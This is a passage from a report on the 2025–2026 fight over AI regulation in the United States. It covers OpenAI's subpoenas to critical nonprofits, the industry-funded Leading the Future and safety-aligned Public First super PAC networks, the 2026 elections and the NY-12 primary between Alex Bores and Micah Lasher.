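Meanwhile, OpenAI had been using the courts to find out who funded its critics. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competing company, had sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit business. As part of its defense, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) to nonprofits that had criticized the conversion. By October 2025, at least seven said they had received one (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Four are in the table, and the others were the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

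| Recipient | Known dispute with OpenAI | What OpenAI asked for, besides links to Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Worked on SB 53 and filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments | Every funder, with amounts and dates; all documents on SB 53 |
| The Midas Project | Published a critical report and organized an open letter on the conversion | Every funder, with amounts and dates; all documents on OpenAI's governance |
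| San Francisco Foundation | Asked the state attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets | All its information on OpenAI's structure and governance |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Not reported | Documents on two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501 |

OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary said the subpoenas were meant to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote on X that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and had quickly taken Musk's side in court, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas routine, said that a request for "all" documents was standard wording that lawyers then negotiate down, and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi,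 reproduces his statements and the text of the requests.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable as it applies to Musk. Encode had chosen to take part in the lawsuit, and a secret payment from Musk, the plaintiff, would have mattered. But one of OpenAI's nine requests to Encode already covered gifts from Musk or his companies. Others covered every other donor and all documents about SB 53, whether or not they mentioned him. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received his subpoena at home in August, while the legislature was still debating the bill. During negotiations over the bill, OpenAI also asked Newsom's office to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed certain federal or international safety agreements. Calvin said this could have exempted OpenAI from important requirements.

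The Midas Project is even less likely to be a front for a billionaire, since its founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee and it had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. Kwon suggested that the group had "suddenly" formed after Musk sued. Johnston replied that it was 19 months old and had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, Futurism reports. Encode also denied receiving money from Musk.

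James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that he found it hard to see how the nonprofits' funding was relevant to the case. In August a magistrate judge limited OpenAI's wider search for evidence, blocking further requests about Musk's offer to buy the company and any part Meta had played in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). That ruling did not decide whether the subpoenas to the nonprofits were proper.

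The groups OpenAI subpoenaed were all trying to influence its restructuring, and some had also worked on state laws that would bind it. Conspicuous spending probably wasn't what made them targets, since one was a one-person organization. OpenAI's questions reflected suspicion about the groups' funding, but the donor it said it was worried about was Musk, and at least two of the groups had no connection with him.

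### Official inquiries in 2026

Federal officials and members of Congress threatened several kinds of nonprofit in 2026, though there is no known congressional inquiry or tax action that year against an AI safety funder over its grants. In the nearest case, House Republicans Jason Smith and John Moolenaar urged the Internal Revenue Service in September to investigate whether money linked to China was supporting opposition to data centers, according to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026). People who object to a data center near their town are often worried about something other than human extinction, and their cause and AI safety often have separate donors.

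A broader threat came from the Treasury. In August the New York Post reported that officials were reviewing the tax-exempt status of left-leaning organizations and wanted to finish much of the work before the midterm elections. A letter of protest published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) lists the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations among the reported targets. None of the three works mainly on AI. According to the letter, federal law forbids senior officials to request an audit of a particular taxpayer. AI safety charities have reason to watch the outcome because they depend on the same tax status and the administration has already named effective altruism as an opponent.

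### What the attacks cost, and who helped

The best-documented burdens came from the subpoenas, and they fell on very small organizations. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Encode had three full-time employees (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*), so even a few days of legal work would have taken up much of its capacity. It refused to hand over any documents.

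Johnston's loss was harder to make up for. Every insurer he approached for legal coverage turned him down, and at least one said the dispute between OpenAI and Musk was the reason. He also had confidential sources to protect, including former OpenAI employees. A group without insurance has to be more careful about whom it criticizes, even if it never pays a fine or loses a case.

The subpoenas brought the groups some unexpected support. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career. Helen Toner, a former board member, accused the company of dishonesty and intimidation in its policy work. Calvin had kept quiet until Newsom signed SB 53 because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. The subpoena did not stop the bill, and the publicity came too late to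 have helped it pass. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation thought the publicity had a drawback, because reporters were now writing about subpoenas instead of the restructuring.

Evidence that the groups lost access or donors is harder to find. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said in October 2025 that the safety lobby was angry about its lost influence, but he was one of its opponents. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use.

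No major donor is known to have stopped giving because of the attacks, and funding may soon grow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic went public in November 2026. Donors who give away profits from its shares will have far more to spend on safety, and critics will find it easier to argue that the groups these donors fund have a stake in Anthropic's success.

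## Industry-funded groups formed in 2025 to oppose AI regulation

Leading the Future launched in late August 2025 to elect legislators who favored light regulation of AI. Technology investors had promised it more than $100 million by the time Sacks described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that November. No other group opposed to strict AI rules has raised as much for elections. Leading the Future's leaders said openly that they were organizing against someone, but it is less clear whether they meant the donors behind AI safety groups, a rival company or the legislators who were writing the laws.

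### Leading the Future and its model

According to the launch announcement in Georgia CEO, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the first backers of Leading the Future were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. They planned super PACs to support and attack candidates, and 501(c)(4) groups to develop policy, score legislators and answer critics. Work would begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

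The main super PAC passes money to two others, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, so that candidates can get help from a group that backs only their party. Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, handles advocacy. According to the Washington news site NOTUS, this type of nonprofit can run advertisements about a named candidate without revealing its donors, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat." In November 2025 the network started a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025).

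The founders took their method from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and investors financed for the 2024 elections. The method, as described in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), is to build up a very large fund, then use it to punish candidates who favor regulation and reward allies in both parties. Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of cryptocurrency, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in a California Senate primary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*). Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. A fund like this can influence senators without spending anything in their races, because they know what happened to Brown.

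The two organizations also had people in common. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors. Leading the Future's two leaders were Josh Vlasto, who was also a Fairshake spokesman, and Zac Moffatt, who runs a Republican consulting firm. Conway had given Fairshake $500,000 but broke with it in an angry email after it turned against Brown, according to Sludge's *AI Industry Picks Up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (2025). A year later he was helping to fund Leading the Future.

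### Promised money and reported money

Leading the Future launched with a promised $100 million. In January 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. The main super PAC reported much less to the Federal Election Commission, $50.3 million by NOTUS's count. Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives $50.8 million, perhaps because it includes $500,000 that Conway gave directly to Think Big. Almost all of the super PAC's money came from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the two Brockmans, who gave $12.5 million each.

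Some of the missing $74 million may have gone to nonprofits, which do not file these reports. But the network's own figures are hard to reconcile. If it had received $125 million and had $70 million left, it had spent $55 million in about four months. Yet its super PACs still held $49.6 million, so they had spent very little, and the only large campaign known from its nonprofit arm cost $10 million. The $125 million probably included pledges for 2026. For example, Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million over two years, but the second half never came.

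Leading the Future's spending can be difficult to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions.

### Meta's separate groups

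Meta formed its own super PACs and did not join Leading the Future. Future Caucus' *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* reports that Meta announced the first, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, one day after Leading the Future launched. The following month it added the American Technology Excellence Project for state elections outside California.

Setting up a super PAC takes longer than a day, so Meta was surely planning its California group before it saw the other announcement. The two sets of donors had apparently decided separately, in the same summer, that they needed to spend money on elections. They had different products, and Meta had a different history with regulators. Their most obvious similarity was their exposure to state laws.

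### What set it off

Vlasto and Moffatt told the Wall Street Journal that there was "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment," and that their organization would be the "counterforce." Few groups describe themselves so plainly as a counter-mobilization. They were also appealing to donors. The organization was raising $100 million and expected more firms to join within weeks, so they had a reason to make the opposition look large. They also accused this force of creating "a patchwork of regulation," so their complaint was partly about laws.

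Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. Without Anthropic's efforts to advance those laws, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." He knows the industry well, but he was not a founder of Leading the Future and was speaking ten months after its launch.

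The dates only partly support Kovacevich. In 2024 Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version of SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against a federal ban on state AI laws. But Anthropic did not endorse SB 53, the California law for which Sacks later attacked it, until September 2025, about two weeks after Leading the Future launched. The founders may have expected the endorsement. Even if Kovacevich is right, he is describing a dispute between companies. Anthropic's lobbying is not philanthropy, although some of the same people have put money into both.

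The failed federal ban on state AI laws fits the timing better. In the spring of 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both been supportive. The Senate removed the provision on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, and Leading the Future launched eight weeks later. Until the Senate vote, the industry could hope that one federal provision would block AI laws in every state. Afterward it needed either a different Congress or friendlier state legislatures, and a super PAC can spend money on both congressional and state elections.

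The loss mattered more because state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. AI safety donors had done little to promote most of these bills, which covered subjects such as faked images, health care and hiring. Andrew Lokay, an analyst at Beacon Policy Advisors, said in a news report reposted by Spiegelstuff (2026) that the emerging patchwork of state laws made compliance harder, which gave companies a reason to enter politics. California and New York, where Leading the Future chose to start, were the states closest to regulating the most advanced models.

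The organization's choice of targets is consistent with this. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that the organization opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, because he had pushed for a stronger version of the state's RAISE Act than the one the governor eventually signed. The organization supported the weaker law. A group mainly opposed to AI safety donors would have had less reason to distinguish between two versions of a bill.

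Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, offers a rough comparison with a case where catastrophic-risk donors played no part. Andreessen Horowitz helped build the same kind of super PAC there to oppose costly rules, which suggests that the firm responds to regulation in much the same way whoever is promoting it. Fairshake's success in 2024 also made a second attempt easier, because the donors already had a tested method and an experienced spokesman. Some of them had been lobbying on AI for years, so part of what looks like new opposition was existing opposition moving into elections.

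The evidence therefore suggests that the industry groups formed mainly in response to the policy threat. AI safety groups helped create that threat by promoting some of the state bills and campaigning against the federal ban. But children's groups and state attorneys general from both parties also opposed the ban, and the 99 to 1 vote did not depend on any one of them. In August 2025, there was no AI safety super PAC of comparable size for Leading the Future to match. The talk of a "vast force" resembles Sacks's account of the billionaires, so press coverage of the donors may have helped the founders raise money, but no known document or donor statement shows that it did.

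### Public First and the competition to raise money

The safety side responded within months by launching Public First, another network of super PACs. Its goal, according to Sledge, was to counter Leading the Future's influence. The network's central organization is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. The nonprofit has ties to three super PACs, and the network, like Leading the Future, has one arm for each party.

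In February 2026, Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the gift as help against a rival that planned to spend $125 million. The headline is misleading because Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. A spokesman told CNBC that the money could be used only to educate the public about AI policy. Reuters reported another $20 million from Anthropic in July.

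Limiting Anthropic's gift to public education is a looser condition than it sounds, because the gift frees other donors' money for campaigns and education can come very close to campaigning. The Spokesman-Review reported that Public First's first advertisements that February praised two Republican candidates, Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's online safety and Pete Ricketts for supporting limits on chip exports to China. It is not known whether Anthropic's gift paid for them.

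Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. Public First Action calls for more openness from AI companies but, like Build American AI, legally keeps donors private. Carson says its other donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X.

The table shows each side's totals as they became public. The announced sums come from the groups themselves.

| Date | Leading the Future | Public First |
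|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than $100 million promised | Not yet formed |
| End of 2025 | $125 million announced; $50.8 million in filings | No known total |
| February 2026 | $125 million planned for the year | $20 million from Anthropic |
| End of June 2026 | More than $24 million spent; $31.5 million left in the main super PAC | $80 million announced; about $20 million spent |
| October 2026 | $140 million raised | No later total known |

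*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) gives the mid-2026 cash figure and reports that the main super PAC had just sent $10 million to each of its party arms. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) gives the October total. By late June the safety side may already have been spending more. Rogelberg cites a count by the publication Transformer that put "pro-safety" super PACs, including some outside Public First, at nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" ones at $22 million.

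These figures mostly show advocates reacting to industry. Public First went from nothing to $80 million in well under a year, while Leading the Future's announced total rose by only 12 percent after its rival appeared. The figures are poor evidence that safety money led to more industry money, but they do not rule it out, because Leading the Future had plenty unspent and could have reacted by spending faster.

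OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described such a reaction in June 2026, though he planned no political donations himself. According to Sina Finance (2026), he told reporters in Washington that if competitors pooled their money to hold OpenAI back, the company had to be able to fight back. He was defending industry donors, but the largest of them had committed their money before Public First existed.

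The two networks disagree less about policy than their spending suggests. Vlasto told CNBC that his side wanted a national framework and was not against state laws as such. Carson's side has fought attempts to override state laws, but he called federal preemption natural if Congress passed something comprehensive. They mainly disagree about how much regulation Congress would adopt in exchange for preemption. The advocates still spent tens of millions of dollars countering Leading the Future, and some of that money might otherwise have paid for research or for lobbying on the bills.

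### The general election of 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the 2026 election cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two main networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

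Both networks had high success rates up to the summer. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported, 25 had won their primaries by early July and only one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. These records mostly reflect the choice of races, since spending small amounts on likely winners earns goodwill and raises the success rate. Fairshake later reported a 92 percent success rate for 2026, and White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

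Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The competitive race it spent the most on was South Carolina's Senate race, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." The table gives other results from the count in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Two of the groups belong to neither network. Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger rules, and Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group.

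| Race | AI money | Republican's result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Graham | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Lost |
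| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |

Fortune's tally of the closest races also showed that most Republicans backed by either camp lost. Fairshake, the original model, did badly too. Sherrod Brown, whose 2024 defeat had established its reputation, won a special election for Ohio's other Senate seat after cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million to stop him.

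Leading the Future had $34 million a week before the vote and ended the cycle with just over $20 million, so it chose to hold money back. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI that might take their jobs. His explanation is plausible, but a group copying Fairshake would have put much of its money into primaries and safe seats anyway.

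### Donors who pulled back

Leading the Future said in February 2026 that a second $25 million from Greg Brockman, one of its largest donors, and his wife would arrive in the first quarter. The money had not arrived by the end of June. That month, Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that the couple had no plans to give more. He wrote that he felt terrible about how the super PAC reflected on the company and that it had become "so much of a distraction." *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the message became public on September 30.

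OpenAI had also been distancing itself from the super PAC. Ten days before Brockman's message, it published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which says that the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates and that no outside political group speaks for it. Employees had criticized Brockman's gift as an attempt by company leaders to block regulation. In July, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, which later claimed that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind. His message partly supports this claim, though he did not mention the alliance.

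In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He had reasons to say so, since a super PAC had become a problem for his company, and he had said in June that he would like money out of politics altogether. But the remark was awkward for his colleague, which makes it more believable.

The best-supported case of provoked opposition in this dispute is the reaction to the industry's spending. Public First formed to counter Leading the Future. Some OpenAI employees then gave money to oppose Leading the Future, which their company's president had financed. He stopped giving, and the group lost a promised $25 million, about as much as it had spent on primaries through June.

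### Data centers and the swing to Democrats

The losses in November are weaker evidence of a backlash against AI money. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and a national swing like that defeats Republicans whoever pays for their advertisements. Democrats also won a Senate race in Texas, where White lists cryptocurrency money but none from AI groups. Public First's preferred Republican in Alabama lost, as did Leading the Future's in South Carolina. If voters had been punishing hostility to AI regulation in particular, Public First's Republicans would probably have done better, but too few of them were in close races to test this.

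Anger over data centers is a separate matter. Voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day, and a Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building one in their area. Opponents mainly cited the environment and quality of life. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that this anger helped Democrats in key races, and Andrews evidently thought it would help her. But voters worried about noise and electricity bills would have been just as worried without Leading the Future, and neither network was mainly fighting over where to build data centers.

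Guardrails Action, the advocacy group associated with Guardrails Alliance, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. Landymore takes this as a sign that the spending was backfiring, but Guardrails Action opposes such spending and had an interest in that result. It also asked about donations, which super PACs may not make to federal candidates. Voters instead see an advertisement with an unfamiliar name at the end, and most will never learn who paid for it.

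AI was also a minor issue for most voters. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39, according to Rogelberg. The industry's candidates lost despite its money, but so much else changed in November that it is unknown whether the money reduced any candidate's vote.

### The prospects for AI legislation

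Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." It had reason to exaggerate, but the election did remove the industry's easiest route to overriding state AI laws. In July the House Republican leader, Steve Scalise, had told CNBC that overriding those laws would be "the foundation of anything we do." From January 2027, Republicans will no longer control what reaches the House floor. Democrats are not united against a national standard. Representative Ted Lieu described bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing," but noted that many Democrats had recently supported a children's online safety bill with federal privacy standards as a minimum. To replace state laws, the industry will probably now have to accept more federal regulation.

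Kovacevich had predicted in June that a Democratic Congress would work on bipartisan AI legislation whatever the super PACs did. If he is right, the prospects for legislation improved mainly because of the swing to Democrats, and neither super PAC network had much effect. President Trump could still veto a bill. Delay helps companies that want few rules, but it also leaves states free to keep writing their own.

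The super PACs' losses may matter more for their effect on individual legislators than for their effect on the seat count. Fairshake's influence depended on the belief that opposing the industry could end a political career, and Brown's return makes that harder to believe. But Leading the Future still has its staff and more than $20 million to use against the next bill.

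## The New York congressional race where both AI camps spent

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, as its first target. He was running to succeed retiring Representative Jerrold Nadler in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers Midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary on June 23, 2026 effectively decided the race. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent. Both AI camps spent heavily, and for much of the race they had to report their spending within a day or two, so their reactions to each other are easier to see here than in the national totals.

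### Why the industry chose Bores

Bores, a former computer engineer, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires major AI developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents to the state.

Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Bores promised to pursue similar rules in Congress, so electing him would not have solved the industry's problem.

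The district was likely to elect someone who favored AI regulation even if Bores lost. Lasher, his strongest rival, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). An $8 million campaign against Bores therefore makes most sense as a message to other legislators. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that the message was a warning that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

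Leading the Future's choice of target indicates that it was opposing a policy. It attacked Bores, who wrote a law, and left alone a co-sponsor who was less closely identified with the law. Nearly all the safety camp's known spending for Bores came after the attacks began, so that spending cannot have been the original reason for them.

### What each side spent

Think Big, Leading the Future's super PAC for Democratic races, had spent $1.2 million on the race by February 13, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, entered six days later with $450,000 for Bores, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported.

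Other groups also supported him. City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) lists You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen financed alone with $3.5 million, and Dream NYC, which got most of its early money from one Anthropic employee. Larsen is also an Anthropic investor.

The table shows spending over the course of the race. The early June figures come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and the June 17 figures come from Brown and colleagues. The final figure for spending against Bores comes from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which draws on federal filings, and the final figure for spending in support of him comes from Rogelberg.

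| Date in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $1.2 million | $450,000 |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| June 17 | $7.6 million | More than $10 million, plus $3.5 million pledged by Larsen |
| Final | $8.2 million | About $19 million |

Published totals for Bores's side range from $13 million to $19 million because they count different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives about $13 million for Public First alone. Subtracting Think Big's $8.2 million from the $21.3 million that Sledge counted for the two networks also gives about $13 million. Larsen added $3.5 million, Dream NYC about $1.8 million and Guardrails Alliance about $300,000, for a total close to $19 million. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million, which would fit if it includes Dream NYC.

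Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have paid for the advertisements directly, though headlines described the race as a fight between the two companies. The money came from executives, employees, investors and Public First's nonprofit. Anthropic helps fund the nonprofit but barred it from spending the company's gift on elections.

Michael Bloomberg, the former New York mayor and Lasher's onetime employer, gave $10 million to Stand for New York PAC, a super PAC that supported Lasher. The PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists no other donor and shows that it had spent $7.5 million on the race by June 3. Nuestro PAC spent more than $3 million against Lasher. City & State suspected a link to the AI fight because one of Nuestro PAC's donors had recently received a large gift from Eric Schmidt's fund. Gothamist's *Micah Lasher wins primary for high profile Manhattan congressional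 seat* puts all outside spending at more than $39 million.

### Who was reacting to whom

The attacks evidently brought in much of the money for Bores. Larsen told The New York Times that Think Big's advertisements disgusted him and that he wanted to be a counterweight. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* reports that the campaign against Bores prompted the Anthropic-linked groups to spend. Some supporters had started giving earlier. Federal records show an Anthropic researcher gave Dream NYC $50,000 in December 2025, two months before Jobs and Democracy PAC entered the race.

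It is less clear whether this support led Think Big to spend more. Its total spending grew by about $7 million after mid-February, but campaigns normally spend most of their money near the vote, and no known record shows how much Think Big had planned to spend.

Most of the money for Bores arrived late. Between early June and the primary, the groups supporting him more than tripled their total, while Think Big nearly doubled its own. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists about $4 million spent for him from June 15 to June 22 and about $71,000 against him. Several entries show identical amounts, so a few may be duplicates, but removing them would still leave a large gap.

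In the contest model, a side that cares only about the dispute at hand never raises its spending by a larger percentage than its opponent does. The approaching deadline affected both sides, so these figures don't isolate how strongly one side's spending responded to the other's. They still suggest that Bores's supporters thought more was at stake than one House seat.

### Whether the attacks helped Bores

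Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He said the backlash had "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." The Verge (2026) reported that an Emerson College poll showed Bores and Lasher nearly tied by May 21.

If Calvin's starting figure is right, Bores's support rose a lot. But Calvin is an ally of the safety camp, and Axios did not cite a poll for his claim. Little-known candidates in an open primary often start with very little support and gain some as voters learn who is running. Bores could have risen for that reason, or because his supporters had spent more on him by early June than Think Big had spent against him.

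Press coverage is better evidence for Calvin's view. Reporters had good reason to cover a state legislator whom some of the richest people in technology were trying to defeat. In May, *AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026) argued in The Verge that the attacks had made people aware of him. Fortune (2026) wrote in early June that the spending "seemed to elevate his campaign" because it let him present himself as the candidate who would regulate a technology that many voters feared. During one break in a televised debate, three of the five commercials were about him.

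His fundraising fits this explanation less well. Bores had raised $2.2 million by the end of 2025, and *NY 12th District Campaign Finance Report* (Yozzo, 2026), an April summary of campaign filings, puts his total at $2.87 million by March 31. He raised only about $640,000 in the first three months of 2026, when the attack advertisements were running. His most committed donors may already have given the legal maximum, and the threat of attacks could have attracted money before the advertisements appeared. Still, his campaign's finances show no surge of small donations from people angry about the advertisements.

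The attacks probably helped Bores, mainly by attracting reporters and super PACs. AI groups spent $2.30 supporting him for every dollar they spent opposing him. Leading the Future presumably did not want that, and it did not celebrate his defeat. When Axios asked about the result, co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favored a national framework.

### Whether his supporters' money hurt him

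Bores's opponents attacked him over the money. Think Big, a super PAC itself funded by technology investors and executives, ran a debate-night advertisement that called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. His rivals also pressed him about his industry backing in a debate on the television station PIX11, according to Particle.news' *AI Money Floods NY‑12 Primary*. Some argued that he would be beholden to Anthropic, and others that Larsen's support would make him friendly to the cryptocurrency industry.

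The charge had some basis. Anthropic employees made 56 contributions to Bores's campaign, worth $186,000, far more than employees of any other AI company on Transformer's list. In February, City & State (2026) found that only 16 percent of the money he had raised came from Manhattan, compared with 68 percent of Lasher's. Carrick Flynn had faced a similar complaint about outside money in Oregon, but Bores was less vulnerable to it because he already represented part of the district in Albany.

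The polls cannot show whether voters cared, and no known survey measured what they thought of Anthropic's connection to Bores. Bores was level with Lasher in late May and lost by four points after his supporters spent roughly another $14 million. That drop could reflect a backlash against the money, a small polling error, or late-deciding voters following Nadler, who had endorsed Lasher in February, and Governor Kathy Hochul. Bloomberg's millions were also helping Lasher during those weeks. Lasher was already the favorite, according to Rogelberg, so he may have won without any backlash.

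The late spending evidently was not enough for Bores to beat Lasher. Voters had been hearing about Bores for months by then, so another digital advertisement may have made little difference. The money may have been wasted without doing any harm.

### Whether AI became a larger issue

In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He then promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. Lasher had campaigned mainly on housing, affordability and opposition to Trump, and he would have been less likely to discuss AI in the speech if the industry had ignored the race.

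He had already co-sponsored the RAISE Act before the primary, so the spending did not create his position. At most, it led him to state his position more publicly and gave him a reason to show that he was independent of both camps. It could also make accepting help from either camp awkward for him later.

The effect on voters is harder to establish because nobody appears to have asked the district's voters how much AI mattered to them before and after the campaign. An NBC News poll in March found that 57 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but most of the advertising in New York came later. Nationally, AI was still a minor issue for most voters. Much of the coverage was about who paid for the advertisements, and a voter could have followed it closely without learning what the RAISE Act requires.

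### A failed strategy or a successful warning

The day before the vote, the journalist Kelsey Piper called the industry's plan a failure in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026). Leading the Future had copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC. Piper argued that Fairshake's method works only on an issue most voters ignore. Few people minded when Fairshake spent $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman, because few cared about cryptocurrency. She thinks Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI, so attacking someone who wants to regulate it draws attention to a popular cause.

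Bores's defeat the next day did not refute Piper's argument, because her evidence was that he had gained support under attack. A bigger problem for her argument is that voters ranked AI low among their concerns, although its importance to them was rising quickly. Sledge's later reporting offers her some support. He suggests that this one primary may have forced the industry to step back from competitive races, though Fairshake's method favors safe seats anyway.

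The opposing view is that punishing one legislator warns the others, even if the seat goes to someone with similar opinions. Many who held this view supported Bores. He had complained that the spending would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the industry wanted to destroy one safety-minded politician to show every other politician what happens to those who resist. A week before the vote, Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that his victory would show other leaders that "the spending can be withstood."

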